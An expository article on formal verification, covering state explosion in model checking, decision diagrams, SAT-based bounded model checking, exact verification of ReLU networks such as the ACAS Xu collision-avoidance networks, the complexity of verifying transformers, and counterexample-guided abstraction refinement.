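# What the fight against state explosion implies for formally verifying advanced AI

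## State explosion and what it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets a precise written specification. The system may be a chip, a program, a communication protocol or a neural network. One branch of the field, model checking, dates from the early 1980s, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently published automatic, exhaustive methods for checking whether a system satisfies a formal property. Its central difficulty is state explosion, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components or variables in the system. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe decades of work on proving things about systems far too large to search state by state. Hardware companies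 now use the results in ordinary design work.

Neural networks pose a superficially similar problem, since the number of cases can double with each added unit. How much the older methods help depends on what we want to prove about a network and how hard it is to prove.

### States, properties and proofs

A transition system consists of a set of states, some of which are initial, and the allowed steps between states. A state is a complete snapshot of what the system remembers at one moment; for a chip, that is the content of every memory bit. Two traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, have nine combined states, including one in which both are green. A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from an initial state, and a correct controller makes the state with both lights green unreachable. "The lights are never both green" is a safety property, a claim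 that nothing bad ever happens. A specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. Writing one is difficult for systems more complex than a crossing.

The basic method of checking a safety property is a search, which *Computer-aided verification* (Clarke and Kurshan, 1996) describes. The search starts from the initial state and generates every state that is one step away. It adds any new states to a pool, expands each of them in the same way, and continues until the pool is empty. If the number of states is finite, the search must end. If it ends without finding a bad state, the property is proved. Otherwise, the path to the bad state is a counterexample that an engineer can replay.

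A test, by contrast, runs the system once and looks at the result. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to randomised testing, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, but also argues that testing "just works" on software of millions of lines where proof did not. Clarke and Kurshan describe a bug that testing missed. A Fujitsu communications chip with about 111,000 gates passed extensive simulation, then began to duplicate and lose data several seconds after power-up. At 156 MHz, reproducing those seconds would have taken hundreds of millions of simulated cycles. The full circuit was also too large for a model checker, so the engineers built a small model of the relevant parts. The checker then took less than half an hour to find the cause, a sequence of more than 50 clock cycles that put the same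 address into a queue twice.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance it accepts. A sound but incomplete tool will sometimes answer "don't know" or report an error in a correct system, but any property it reports as proved does hold. An unsound tool gives no such guarantee, however often it is right.

### Two exponential counts

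A system of n processes with m states each can have m^n combined states. Three processes with four states each have 64, while twenty components with ten states each have 10^20. A computer that visited a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to visit all 10^20, and adding one more component would increase that to 32,000 years. The number of states also grows exponentially with the amount of data, since an n-bit counter has 2^n states. Clarke and Kurshan give the example of a program that stores 250 bits, roughly the space of thirty letters of text, and so has at least 2^250 states. Clarke and colleagues consider plain enumeration adequate for systems of about a million states, which is roughly the number that twenty bits produce.

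These are counts of possible combinations. The reachable states may be far fewer, as with the traffic lights, and may follow a regular pattern.

A neural network in its simplest form is a function from one list of numbers to another, and it has no states in this sense. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear operation to each resulting number. In a ReLU network that operation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is either off (output 0) or on (output z). A layer computes ReLU(Ax + b) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

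Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and adding ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to x₂ gives the larger input. So the network computes max(x₁, x₂), and two lines of algebra prove this for infinitely many inputs. Bollig compares it with a network of the same shape that has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, the sort that training produces. This second network comes close to the maximum in three tests, with outputs of 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), but it does not approximate the maximum on all inputs. Its three output weights are all positive, a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and the final constant is 0.07, so the output can never fall below 0.07. On (−5, −5), the network returns 0.07, while the maximum is −5.

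The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to analyse. Three ReLUs allow 2^3 = 8 on/off patterns, although in Bollig's maximum network two of the eight never occur, because ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) cannot both be on. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90. A naive solver that splits every ReLU into its two cases would have to solve that many subproblems, and Katz and colleagues saw this blow-up in practice. They still proved properties of these networks, for example that the system always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

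Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the two counts are similar only up to a point. In a program, the difficulty of reaching a state has to do with the length of the path to it. In a feed-forward network, the number of layers fixes that length in advance, and the difficulty lies in the breadth of a continuous input space.

### Three objects of proof

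People who speak of verifying an AI system may have in mind one pass through a network, a closed loop, or a language-model agent.

The case described so far is one pass through the network. The weights are fixed, the specification defines a set of inputs, and the claim is that every output for that set meets some condition. Bollig's list of such claims includes robustness (a small change to an image does not change its label), fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same decision) and equivalence (a small network gives the same answers as the large one it replaces). The list does not include a general statement of what makes an image a picture of a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could write one would probably not need the network.

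In a closed loop, a controller's outputs change the world that supplies its next inputs. An ACAS Xu network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the network runs again on the new geometry. "The aircraft never collide" is a claim about this loop. Verifying it requires a model of how aircraft fly and a proof that covers every step. No property of a single pass implies it, because a network could always advise a turn at close range and the turn could still come too late. The loop is again a transition system, and it has infinitely many states because they are made of positions and speeds, which are real numbers.

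A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, feeds the model's output back into its input, and takes actions such as running code or editing files. Its state includes the text so far and everything its tools can change. Results about the model do not automatically hold for the agent. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) treats transformers with unlimited numerical precision, those with finite precision, and agents as separate cases, and lists theorems that hold for the first but cannot simply be applied to the other two.

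### How hard the problems are in the worst case

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of their description. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers. The classes below are listed from easier to harder.

| Class | Plain meaning | Verification problem at this level |
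|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in time that grows like a fixed power of the input size | One pass through a ReLU network, with a fixed cap on the number of ReLUs |
| NP | A "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly | One pass through any ReLU network |
| PSPACE | Solvable with modest memory, however long it takes | Safety of a compactly described finite system |
| NEXPTIME | Like NP, but the certificate may be exponentially long | Transformers with an input limit in binary |
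| EXPSPACE | Solvable with exponentially large memory | Simple transformers on inputs of any length |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every instance correctly | Transformers in several idealised models |

A compact description of a system, such as a circuit diagram, lists its parts rather than its states. Checking safety from such a description is PSPACE-complete. The check needs only modest memory because an algorithm can repeatedly halve the path between two states. To find out whether one state can lead to another within 2^k steps, it tries every possible state as the midpoint, checks each half in the same way, and reuses the same memory for each attempt. With n bits of state, about n rounds of halving are enough, so the memory stays small while the running time becomes enormous. Clarke and colleagues note that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case if P differs from PSPACE.

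Verifying one pass through a ReLU network means deciding whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof. The original proof used such an input as the certificate, but inputs are lists of real numbers, and the proof didn't limit how many digits they could have. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLUs are on and off. Given the pattern, each ReLU becomes a pair of linear conditions, and the resulting linear program can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in P if the number of ReLUs is capped at a constant.

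The proof that the problem is also as hard as anything in NP uses a network that imitates a logical formula, so that finding a forbidden output amounts to finding values that make the formula true. The inputs have to behave like the truth values 0 and 1, but the gadget Katz and colleagues designed to enforce this let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem is this hard even for networks with only one layer and one output. A short certificate can show that a network violates a safety property, but nobody knows a general way to give a short certificate that no violation exists.

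Whether NP is larger than P was still an open question in early December 2026, though most specialists believe it is. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the two-theorist blog Computational Complexity, illustrates NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, for which no known method is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P and NP differ at 96%. He wrote shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst formulas take time truly exponential in their number of variables. NP-completeness is therefore still evidence against a fast general method, but it no longer supports the belief that worst-case time must grow like 2^n.

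The complexity of verifying transformers, the networks behind large language models, is harder to classify, largely because their input can have any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a sequence and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. It examines whether a given encoder accepts any input at all. This is undecidable for a class of encoders modelled on those that theorists commonly study, so no automatic verifier for that class can be both sound and complete. The problem becomes decidable if input length is limited. It is then NP-complete if a limit of 1,000 symbols adds 1,000 to the size of the problem, and NEXPTIME-complete if the limit adds only 10, its number of binary digits. Fixed-width arithmetic, as on real hardware, also makes the problem decidable, but it remains NEXPTIME-hard when the encoder may mark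 positions in the text in arbitrary ways.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, raised the bound further. In their model, each position in the text attends to exactly one other position. Even so, deciding whether the transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, because small transformers can check very large counters. For example, an input might consist of blocks numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a separator after each. At each separator, the transformer attends to the previous one and checks that the number has increased by one, so four bits force sixteen blocks. By stacking such rows and adding checks between them, they obtain transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308. This hardness holds even if P = NP, because EXPSPACE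 is provably larger than P. The paper also reports a 2026 result by Sälzer and others that verification is undecidable for transformers with more realistic attention, no information about position, and finite but unbounded precision.

Questions about how a deployed language model responds to its inputs are decidable in principle, because its context window and precision are finite and one could try every input. Decidability alone is of little practical use, however, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. If an agent has access to storage that can grow without limit, most interesting questions about it are undecidable, as Donaldson notes of software with unbounded state.

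### Worst cases and real cases

Worst-case complexity does not settle what people can verify. Specialists believe PSPACE, the class for verifying circuits with memory, is harder than NP, the class for verifying single passes through ReLU networks. Yet Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2009 that engineers routinely verify many large industrial systems, with hardware as the strongest case. They also reported that solvers for the standard NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, improved so much on practical instances that they became the key technology for model checking. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) calls NP-completeness, which textbooks once treated as a reason to give up, a starting point for trying other approaches.

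A single pass through a neural network corresponds to a circuit without memory, and verifying either is NP-complete. A network in a closed loop corresponds to a circuit with memory, and it may be harder to verify than a chip. Bollig covers recurrent networks, which carry internal values from one step to the next. For these networks, whether any input leads to acceptance is undecidable.

Still, a worst-case theorem describes only the hardest instance of each size. The hard instances in these proofs are networks built to encode a logic puzzle or transformers built to act as very large counters, and a trained network need not resemble either. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, which reduced the search by an order of magnitude or more.

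Success in verifying circuits is not a good reason to expect success with neural networks. People design circuits in modules, repeat the same parts many times, and limit what passes between them, for reasons that have little to do with proof. Training puts no comparable pressure on a network's weights. People also design software, yet Donaldson describes formal methods before recent advances in AI as "islands of success" in a field with very limited practical impact. Clarke and Kurshan had already noted in 1996 that the known techniques work on some models and not on others, and that the challenge is to determine in advance which.

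For neural networks, the question becomes whether the ones people train and use have structure that a proof can exploit. Bergsträßer and colleagues pose this as a challenge for transformers, which they describe as still largely out of reach of verification tools. They propose trying symbolic model-checking methods on transformers despite the EXPSPACE bound, and looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters.

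## Decision diagrams, satisfiability solvers and exact search in networks

The basic search keeps a pool of states and expands them one at a time, so its memory use grows with the number of states it has found. Clarke and colleagues recount that in the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a model checker could store a formula for a set of states instead of a list of its members. The formula "the last bit is 0" describes about nine quintillion of the values that a 64-bit register can hold. This helps only if the sets that come up during a search have short formulas and a program can compute with those formulas without listing the members.

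### Binary decision diagrams

McMillan used ordered binary decision diagrams, a data structure that the computer scientist Randal Bryant had developed. A diagram is a flow chart for deciding whether a state belongs to a set. Each node tests one bit and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1. Two final nodes stand for "in the set" and "not in the set", and every path tests the bits in the same order.

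Two rules keep the diagram small. The program merges nodes that have identical continuations, and it deletes any node whose two exits lead to the same place, because the bit's value makes no difference there. For a given order of the bits, each set then has exactly one diagram, so a program can tell whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams. It can also compute the union or intersection of two sets in time that grows at most with the product of the two diagram sizes.

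The order in which a decision diagram reads the bits can greatly affect its size. Suppose a diagram represents the set of states in which two n-bit numbers, a and b, are equal, and first suppose it reads their bits alternately, in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on. After reading a₁, it needs two nodes for b₁, one for each value of a₁. If b₁ differs from a₁, the state is not in the set. If they match, the diagram only has to check whether the remaining bits agree. That check is the same for both values of a₁, so the two paths merge into a single node for a₂. Each position therefore needs three nodes, and the two final nodes bring the total to 3n + 2.

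Now suppose the diagram reads all of a before any of b. It then needs a separate node for each of the 2^n possible values of a, because no two of them have the same continuation. The a half is a full binary tree with 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 nodes. The b half starts with 2^n nodes for b₁. The number halves with each later bit, because a bit that has matched no longer matters, and reaches two for bₙ. The b half therefore has 2^(n+1) − 2 nodes. With the two final nodes, the total is 3 × 2^n − 1. For 32-bit numbers, the interleaved diagram has 98 nodes and the separated one has about 12.9 billion, although both describe the same set.

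Some functions have no good variable order. Clarke and colleagues give the example of the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers. The decision diagram for that bit grows exponentially with n whatever the order.

### Computing the reachable states

To search with diagrams, the model checker also writes the allowed steps as a formula T(v, v′), which is true when state v′ can follow state v. It starts with the set R₀ of initial states and repeatedly adds every state that is one step away:

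Rᵢ₊₁(v′) = Rᵢ(v′) or there is a v such that Rᵢ(v) and T(v, v′)

One such operation finds the successors of every state in the set, however many states it contains. When a round adds no new states, the computation has reached a fixed point, and the set contains exactly the reachable states. The checker then intersects this set with the set of bad states. If the intersection is empty, the safety property holds.

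A three-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, wrapping round after 6, shows both the strength and a limit of this method. The successive sets are {0}, {0, 2}, {0, 2, 4} and {0, 2, 4, 6}, and the next round adds nothing. The diagram for the final set needs only one test, whether the last bit is 0. For a 64-bit counter of the same kind, the final diagram is no larger, but this search would need about 2^63 rounds because each round still adds only one state.

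*Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*, by Burch, Clarke and colleagues, presented the method in 1992. Clarke and colleagues report that later refinements raised the figure to more than 10^120. These results showed that a large number of states is not in itself an obstacle, but not that a checker can handle any system with 10^20 states. Just 67 bits of memory can produce that many states, and about 400 bits can produce 10^120. The size of a diagram depends on how regular the set of states it represents is, and Clarke and colleagues attribute the success to regularity in the state spaces of circuits and protocols.

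Intel later relied on related methods for a commercial processor. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes how a team verified the part of the Core i7 that carries out its microinstructions. They used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on formulas instead of particular 0s and 1s. Formal verification became the main check on this component, and the team dropped coverage-driven testing of it entirely. The project took about twenty person-years. Correct behavior was easier to specify than it is for most software, since there is little room for dispute about what an addition or a shift should return.

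### Bounded model checking and learned conflicts

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or shows that none exist. Bounded model checking uses such a solver to look for counterexamples of limited length. It makes a separate copy of the state variables for each moment from 0 to k and asks whether the following formula can be true, where I describes the initial states and B the bad ones:

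I(v₀) and T(v₀, v₁) and … and T(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) and (B(v₀) or … or B(vₖ))

Any solution to the formula is a step-by-step path to a bad state. If there is no solution, no bad state is reachable within k steps, and the engineer can increase k and try again. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memories) and 9,499 inputs. Its formula had 4 million variables and 12 million clauses, and the solver found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

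The method finds bugs more readily than it proves their absence. A proof would require k to be as large as the system's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two states. The diameter also appears to be hard to compute from a circuit description, and the 64-bit counter has a diameter of about 2^63. Other methods, including those that search for an inductive invariant, can complete the proof without unrolling that far.

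Solvers cope with millions of variables largely because they learn from failed guesses. They work on formulas made of clauses, each of which joins several literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with four clauses, which amount to these rules:

- If p is true, q is true.
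- If q is true, r is true.
- If p is true and t is false, s is true.
- r and s are not both true.

Suppose the solver's third guess is that t is false and its sixth is that p is true. The rules then force q, r and s to be true, which breaks the last rule. The solver traces the contradiction back to these two guesses alone and adds a new clause, "p is false or t is true". The fourth and fifth guesses did not contribute to the contradiction, so the solver undoes them along with the sixth, keeps the third, and concludes that p is false. The clause remains valid for the rest of the search. Because it has only two literals, it rules out a quarter of all assignments, however many variables the formula has.

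Satisfiability solving has since overtaken decision diagrams in hardware verification. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, say this happened because diagrams struggle with complex arithmetic. They add that both methods can still take days on even a small circuit module, or never finish, so engineers often check only a bounded number of steps. Their prototype trains a small neural network as a proof certificate, which a solver then checks. On 194 standard hardware problems, with time limits below five hours, it completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial model checker and 60% more than ABC, an academic one. Mature tools evidently still fail on some problems that another method can solve.

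Solvers can also fail on problems they previously solved. Donaldson describes this brittleness in solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extend satisfiability solving to arithmetic and other kinds of data. Renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a successful proof time out. At Amazon Web Services, small and apparently unrelated edits have broken proofs in projects written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Engineers on its authorization engine reported that the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments. A finished proof remains valid, but brittleness makes it hard to predict whether the next version of a system will verify. This is a particular concern for neural networks because retraining can change every weight at once.

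### A network as linear constraints and switches

The same solvers can work on a ReLU network, because the network has an exact description in terms of linear constraints and on/off choices. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Let y be its output, and let d be a switch that is either 0 or 1. Four inequalities capture the ReLU:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

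If d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If d = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The limits l and u come from bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute limits that contain every value the network can take on the given inputs. If the limits show that z is never negative, or never positive, the ReLU needs no switch.

To prove a property, the verifier adds the permitted inputs and the negation of the property, then shows that the constraints have no solution. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two ReLUs:

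x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

The verifier has to prove that the output is never positive when x₁ is between −1 and 1 and x₂ is between −2 and 2. It first tries x₄ off. The output is then −x₃ − 1, which is at most −1, so a counterexample would need x₄ on. With x₄ on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, which forces x₂ to be at least 0 and the input of x₃ to be at least 0.5. So x₃ must be on, and the verifier does not have to try x₃ off. With both ReLUs on, the output is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. The verifier completes the proof after checking two of the four on/off patterns.

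Searches of this kind, called branch and bound, split the problem into cases whenever the computed bounds are too loose to decide it. One split can settle many other ReLUs if the bounds are good, but the search approaches the full 2^n cases if they are poor.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The ACAS Xu networks were the first realistic test of exact search. The collision avoidance system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that replaced the table take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters.

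Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built to check the networks, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the input and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. For example, a network with two ReLUs can compute the absolute value of its input. To check whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5, Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so Reluplex raises one of those to 0.5 too. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which also moves the network's input to 0.5. All the constraints now hold, and the solver has found an answer without splitting either ReLU into its active and inactive cases. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five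 times.

Reluplex solved all eight simple properties in a comparison with a four-hour limit. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved two properties each and the others solved none. Katz and colleagues then tested Reluplex on properties that matter for flight. The times below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex gave an answer.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Time | Case splits |
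|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 | Proved | 11 hours | 76,020 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | | |
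| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours | 116,697 |

For the first property, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, compared with 2^300 possible activation patterns. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed all the others. Proof time also depended on the size of the input region. Around one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same within a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

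Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The counterexamples were real, but the requirement had been too strict. Katz and colleagues decided that the failures were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

Reluplex also lost its theoretical guarantee of soundness in practice. It used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *PICID* that leading verifiers still occasionally give wrong answers. Their tool writes out a proof that an independent program checks with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of its proofs passed, and in the one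 case where the tool gave an unsound answer, the proof marked the steps that could have caused it.

By 2023 the ACAS Xu benchmark was easy. In tests by Duong and colleagues, the verifier nnenum settled all 186 combinations of network and property within 15 minutes each, including the one in the table that Reluplex had failed to settle. They also stress how small these networks are. Because the networks have only five inputs, a verifier can cut the input region into pieces and check each separately. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

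### Conflict learning in networks

Reluplex already used part of the satisfiability solvers' technique. If a contradiction that appeared after the eighth nested split followed from the fifth, it undid the last three splits together. But it did not turn the contradiction into a clause that would prune other parts of the search. Duong and colleagues argue that early network verifiers lost this benefit by moving the on/off choices from the solver's logical part to its arithmetic part.

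NeuralSAT moves the choices back to the logical part of the verifier, where each ReLU has a variable that is true when the ReLU is on. The logical part assigns values to these variables, and the arithmetic part checks whether any permitted input fits them and could violate the property. If none can, NeuralSAT identifies the values responsible, stores a clause that excludes that combination, and backtracks. From time to time it discards its current assignments and restarts in a different order, keeping the clauses.

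Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 problems about image classifiers, chosen because two leading verifiers had failed to solve them within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58, against 38 with restarts turned off. Both versions learned clauses from conflicts, so the 53% gain measures the effect of restarts rather than of conflict learning. Duong and colleagues reason that restarting helps only because the solver keeps the clauses it has learned. That is plausible, although the median number of guesses fell by only 9%. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that did not learn from conflicts at the time, solved all 60.

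### How far a learned conflict reaches

In circuits, a single conflict often rules out a vast number of cases, and Duong and colleagues suggest that the same is true of networks. In their largest network, which had 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses had 16 literals on average, and a clause of that length could exclude 2^62448 on/off patterns. This is one in 65,536 of all the patterns, the same share that an ordinary branch-and-bound search removes each time it closes a branch after 16 splits. A learned clause helps the search more than closing the branch does only if it is shorter than the list of splits that led there, or if it also applies in a part of the search that is still unexplored.

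Users often run a verifier on a series of related questions about one network, such as whether a label is stable within a distance of 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075. If a combination of on/off choices for the ReLUs is impossible for a large input region, it is also impossible for any smaller region inside it, so the verifier can safely reuse that conflict there. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) added this reuse to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, and counted how often an inherited conflict closed a branch or fixed a ReLU.

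| Task | Conflicts recorded | Times they had an effect | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe perturbation of a handwritten digit | 107.4 | 8.2 | 1.35 times faster |
| Checking a safety certificate for spacecraft docking, splitting the input region | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.92 times faster |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign label | 92.1 | 2.3 | 844 pixels on average instead of 849 |

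The numbers of conflicts and effects are averages per task. The first task had about one effect for every 13 conflicts, and the third had one for every 40. The third row covers only the 70 of 1,000 images that produced any conflicts to reuse. A few effects can still save a good deal of time, because each may cut off a large subtree. In the first task, the number of digits solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. But a factor of two is modest compared with the gains from conflict learning on circuits.

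Part of the reason may be how Elsaleh and colleagues record conflicts. Their clause lists every choice on the refuted branch, including those that played no part in the contradiction. Isac and colleagues derive shorter clauses with a tool that combines Marabou with a modern satisfiability solver, an integration that *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still described as ongoing work. When linear arithmetic refutes a branch, a weighted sum of constraints yields an impossibility such as 0 ≤ −1. Any choice whose constraints have zero weight is irrelevant to the refutation, so the tool leaves it out of the clause. Measuring reuse with these shorter clauses would be a fairer test of how well conflicts generalise.

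Networks are also likely to be harder to search than circuits, whatever the method. The circuit formula with 4 million variables had only about three clauses per variable, so a contradiction can involve just a few clauses. An ACAS Xu network has about 44 weights and constants for every ReLU, and each ReLU after the first layer depends on all 50 in the layer before. A refutation may therefore have to add up many small contributions, which produces long clauses. Bounded model checking of a circuit also uses the same transition formula at every step, so a clause that follows from that formula alone at one step holds at every other step. The layers of a feed-forward network generally have different weights, so a conflict in one layer has no counterpart in the next.

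Even so, the idea has spread to α,β-CROWN. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes BICCOS, a method that turns refuted branches into additional linear constraints on all the branches still open. If none of these constraints help, BICCOS behaves like an ordinary search. In the 2025 network verification competition, α,β-CROWN with BICCOS came first and NeuralSAT second (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning team nevertheless describes the core of its tool as fast bound propagation on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound.

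## Abstraction and refinement

Abstraction discards detail from a system before the search starts, whereas exact search keeps every detail and relies on the solver to handle the resulting number of cases. An abstraction is a simpler model of the system that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly others. An abstraction of a program might omit the values of most variables, and an abstraction of a neural network might keep only a range for each neuron's output.

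### Proofs carry over, alarms may not

Every run of the original system has a counterpart in the abstraction, and if the run reaches a bad state, so does its counterpart. So if a checker shows that no run of the abstraction reaches a bad state, the original is safe too, even though the checker never searched it. Finding a path to a bad state is weaker evidence about the original. The abstraction leaves out details and therefore allows some combinations of steps that the original does not, so the path may exist only in the abstraction.

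Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, write the same rule for a network f and its abstraction f̂:

unsat(f̂, P, Q) ⟹ unsat(f, P, Q)

Here "unsat" means no permitted input in P produces a forbidden output in Q. If f̂ can produce a forbidden output on an input where f does not, the result is a false alarm.

The rule covers only safety properties. A claim such as "the controller can always return to a safe state" might hold for the abstraction only because of behaviour that the original lacks.

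### The refinement loop

A false alarm shows which missing detail caused it, and a verifier can add that detail and try again. Edmund Clarke and four co-authors published this loop in 2000 as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The following small program, of a kind common in textbooks, shows how it works:

```
repeat
    lock()
    old = count
    if a request is waiting
        unlock()
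        count = count + 1
until count == old
unlock()
```

The program starts without the lock. It must never call lock() while it holds the lock, or unlock() while it does not.

The first abstraction keeps the position in the program and one bit recording whether the program holds the lock. It omits the variables count and old, so the test at the end of the loop can have either result. The model checker soon finds a path to an error, in which the program takes the lock, no request is waiting, the loop repeats, and the program calls lock() again.

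A solver then checks this path against the real program. The path sets old equal to count and changes neither afterwards, so the test must succeed, the loop cannot repeat, and the alarm is false. The contradiction depends on whether count equals old, so the verifier adds a second bit to track this. The assignment sets the bit to true, and adding 1 to count then sets it to false.

This bit completes the proof, because only two situations can now arise at the test. If no request was waiting, the program holds the lock and the two numbers are equal, so the loop ends and the final unlock() is legal. If a request was waiting, the program has released the lock and the numbers differ, so the loop repeats and lock() is legal. The abstraction has at most four states at each line of the program, whereas two 32-bit numbers alone have 2^64 combinations of values. If the programmer had forgotten to increase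 count, the checker would have found a path that calls unlock() twice, and the solver would have confirmed it as a real bug.

The loop does not always end. Consider a second program:

```
x = 0; y = 0
while input remains: x = x + 1; y = y + 1
while x != 0:        x = x - 1; y = y - 1
check that y == 0
```

Without any facts about x and y, the checker reports a false alarm in which neither loop runs. The verifier can rule it out by tracking whether y = 0. In later false alarms the loops run once, twice and three times, and the verifier may respond to each with facts about particular numbers, such as x = 1 and y = 1. Every round is correct and removes a few paths, but infinitely many remain. The fact x = y would rule out all of them, but the refinement step is not guaranteed to choose it. Donaldson lists this divergence among the basic limits of automatic verification. No method of choosing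 facts can avoid it for all programs, because the underlying problem is undecidable. In a finite system refinement must end, since each step divides at least one abstract state, but it may take very long.

### Drivers, flight control and GPU kernels

Microsoft's SLAM project, which Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani started around 2000, applied the loop to Windows device drivers. A faulty driver can crash the computer, and drivers must follow rules for calling the operating system, many of them similar to the lock rule above. SLAM turned a driver's C code into a program with only true/false variables, one for each fact it tracked, and searched that program with decision diagrams. Microsoft gave the resulting tool, Static Driver Verifier, to driver developers, and Donaldson counts it among the field's few successes. SLAM relied on checking properties that depend on few facts, since a driver may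 move a lot of data, but whether it releases a lock seldom depends on what the data contain.

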